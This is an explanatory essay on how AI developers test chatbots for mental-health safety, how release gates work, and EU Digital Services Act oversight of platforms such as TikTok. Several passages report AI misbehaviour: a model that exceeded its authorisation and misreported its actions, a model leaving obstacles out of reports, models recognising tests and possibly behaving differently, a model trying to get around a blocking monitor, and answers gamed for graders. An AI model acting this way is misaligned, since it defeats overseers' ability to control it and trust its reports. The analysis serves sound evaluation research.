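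A test can be part of a review without stopping a release. When OpenAI later compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5.1 gave acceptable replies to only 68% of the mental-health prompts, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2's thinking version.

These tests can exaggerate progress because the company builds them around its existing models' failures. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of prompts, but not the same 10%. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. Also testing both models on an ordinary sample of conversations would show how much of the gap is real.

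More recent tests simulate whole conversations. Another model plays a user who puts pressure on the chatbot and adapts to its replies, so the test can reveal problems that emerge only after many messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models released in August 2026, gives the share of the chatbot's messages that complied with the company's safety policies:

| Subject of the simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
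|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The two August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on all three subjects, and its decline on self-harm was statistically significant. Its share of messages that broke the policies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. If such messages were independent, a simulated conversation with ten replies would have a 65% chance of including at least one, up from 29%.

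OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Both results could be right, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and real users may rarely be as difficult. The simulations also test the model without the additional safeguards that ChatGPT uses.

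The value of the online result depends on the size of the experiment, which the system card doesn't give. Suppose 0.15% of users discuss suicide during the test and 5% of them receive an undesirable reply from the old model. An experiment with about 105,000 users per group could detect a tripling of the 5% rate, but detecting a 20% rise would take 5.8 million per group. A moderately large experiment could therefore rule out an increase as big as the one in the simulations but miss a smaller one that still affected many people.

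Keeping the old model would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On prompts about eating disorders, the share of replies that were acceptable under OpenAI's standards for teenagers rose from 64% to 81%, though about one in five replies to these hard prompts still fell short. A company that gave strict priority to the self-harm score would have had to forgo these improvements, at least until it fixed the problem.

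OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulated conversation, and on conversations in which no single message reveals a risk of self-harm or violence. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests. That matters for a release decision because a chatbot could score well on safety by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

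### A release that OpenAI cancelled

A release gate is a test that a version must pass before it reaches users, whatever its other results. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a launch over such tests. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it did only what it was authorised to do and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

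This is good evidence that a safety result can stop a major release. It is weaker evidence that a gate would protect users from an overly engaging chatbot, since neither evaluation concerned users' well-being. Businesses also don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so safety and commercial interests largely coincided. By contrast, OpenAI released HH, a version of GPT-4o that raised concerns but that people returned to more often.

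In August, only weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a model despite its result in self-harm simulations. There may be good reasons for treating the two models differently, such as the reassuring online experiments. But the August system card gives no minimum score for the simulations, so outsiders can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to hold the model back. Publishing a minimum would make the release standard easier to check and harder to relax under commercial pressure.

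The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its system card, notes that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. That problem resembles one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1, so the gate doesn't seem to require improvement on every measure.

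Safety concerns can also interrupt a project earlier. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back some large training runs until they met new safety and security requirements. A company could treat user safety the same way by pausing training when results on tests for emotional reliance got worse, before it had a finished product and a launch date to defend.

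In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A gate that the company controls depends on the company staying willing to lose money, and it may be less willing when a competitor is gaining users.

### Anthropic's and Google's tests

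Other developers publish different measures, which makes comparison difficult. In December 2025 Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 4.5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. When it took over real conversations begun with older Claude models, the figure fell to 70%. Publishing only the first figure would make the same model look much better.

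Anthropic's 86% and the 90% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on self-harm can't show which chatbot is safer, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. If each of a chatbot's messages had an independent 98.5% chance of being acceptable, it would get through ten of them without a mistake 86% of the time. The two companies also used different scenarios and standards.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave percentage changes from the previous model in broad categories such as text safety and tone. Readers could see whether a category had improved, but not how often the model failed someone in crisis. For that they needed outside tests, such as one by Common Sense Media, which found that Gemini and three other chatbots often missed signs of mental illness.

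A shared test would make comparison easier. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open set of mental-health conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card, includes it alongside the simulated conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) instead uses the mental-health conversations from an existing OpenAI test, which clinicians then reviewed. Its graders are models from several companies, which reduces the risk that a model scores well because its grader has similar tendencies.

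### When the safety score becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to a safety score too, once the score decides whether a model can launch. Even if nobody cheats, repeated attempts can let an unsafe model through. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the safety test by luck. If a team submits ten slightly different unsafe versions and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The company could guard against this by testing any version that passes again with new prompts.

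A model can also learn to score higher without giving better answers. OpenAI warns that longer answers can get higher marks on HealthBench, its test of medical advice, because they are more likely to mention something the grader is looking for, so the company deducts points for length. On the professional version of the test, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. This correction works because OpenAI knew about the problem. A model might also raise its safety score by adding a hotline number to an otherwise careless reply, and a grader would need separate instructions to notice that the rest was careless.

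One defence is to keep the test away from the people and systems that train the model. In some tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to manipulation, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also wrote several alignment tests after training had ended, so Astra could not have learned the answers in training. In one of these, Astra never tried to get around a second model that had blocked its action, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases.

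The mental-health simulations may be less independent. OpenAI writes that they have "enabled continued improvements in safety performance", which suggests that it uses them to find and fix weaknesses. That is a sensible use, but it makes the simulations less reliable for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A company could keep two sets of simulated users, one for developers and another that only a separate evaluation team can see.

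Companies can also replace tests regularly. OpenAI has introduced harder prompts as models approached perfect scores on the old ones, and it dropped some tests of hidden instructions for the same reason. But frequent changes make progress over several years hard to follow, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards. It partly solves the problem by running older models on the new tests. It could also keep a few old tests unchanged to see whether performance on them declines.

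Hidden and changing tests offer less protection against a model that recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of models doing simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of tasks and GPT-6 Sol's in 4.8%, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.75% in the real tasks on which the simulations were based. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a chatbot behaves well only when it suspects a test, it could treat a real person in distress differently.

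OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Sol behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol because it recognised that it was being tested. GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour across all the tasks, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the models had shown awareness of being tested. The improvement therefore does not seem to depend on awareness that the models expressed, though a model might recognise a test without writing that down. The tasks also involved coding, so the result may not carry over to conversations with lonely users.

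Evaluators who don't share the developer's targets provide a different kind of protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute gains nothing from a successful ChatGPT launch, and its testers found missing parental alerts that OpenAI had not reported. Such groups have their own incentives, since alarming results attract attention, and they may not know exactly how a product works. OpenAI objected, for example, that alerts take several hours to start. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could have settled this, but few developers give such access unless a law requires it.

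### Outside evaluation under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. This is one of the Act's strictest rules, which apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess the risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. A chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

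In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings under the requirement to assess new features, because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards programme within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. An A/B test of engagement would probably have favoured a feature that rewarded people for watching, but the Commission, as an outside authority, applied a different standard.

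Each designated company must also pay for an independent audit every year. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the Act bars a firm from doing the audit if it sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. A firm also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to adopt measures or explain why it won't follow the recommendations. The auditor, like the one in Meta's settlement, can't block a new ranking formula.

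An auditor can also do a thorough job and learn little about harm. The company writes the risk assessment, and if it covers only average use, the auditor may still confirm that the company followed its own method correctly. To find out whether a feed harms its heaviest users, the auditor would have to request separate results for those users or run its own tests.

The Commission can look beyond the company's method. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users. The Commission also thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It wanted TikTok to treat these engagement figures,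 which a platform already collects, as warnings.

The Commission also considered TikTok's existing protections too weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would challenge them. The findings are preliminary, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unlike a fixed payment, the threat of such a fine can change which design is more profitable.

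The Act also lets researchers study harm without relying on a company's own tests. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from designated platforms to study risks in the EU. Even access to public data has caused conflict. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

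Internal data could make the study of 950 cases possible. Researchers could ask people who had been through a crisis for permission to get their platform records, including which ranking formulas they had received in past experiments and how much they had used the app at night. Platforms would have to keep those records long enough, hospitals and patients would have to cooperate, and privacy law would limit what researchers could link. But a platform that had randomly assigned users to different feeds would already have half of the evidence the researchers need.
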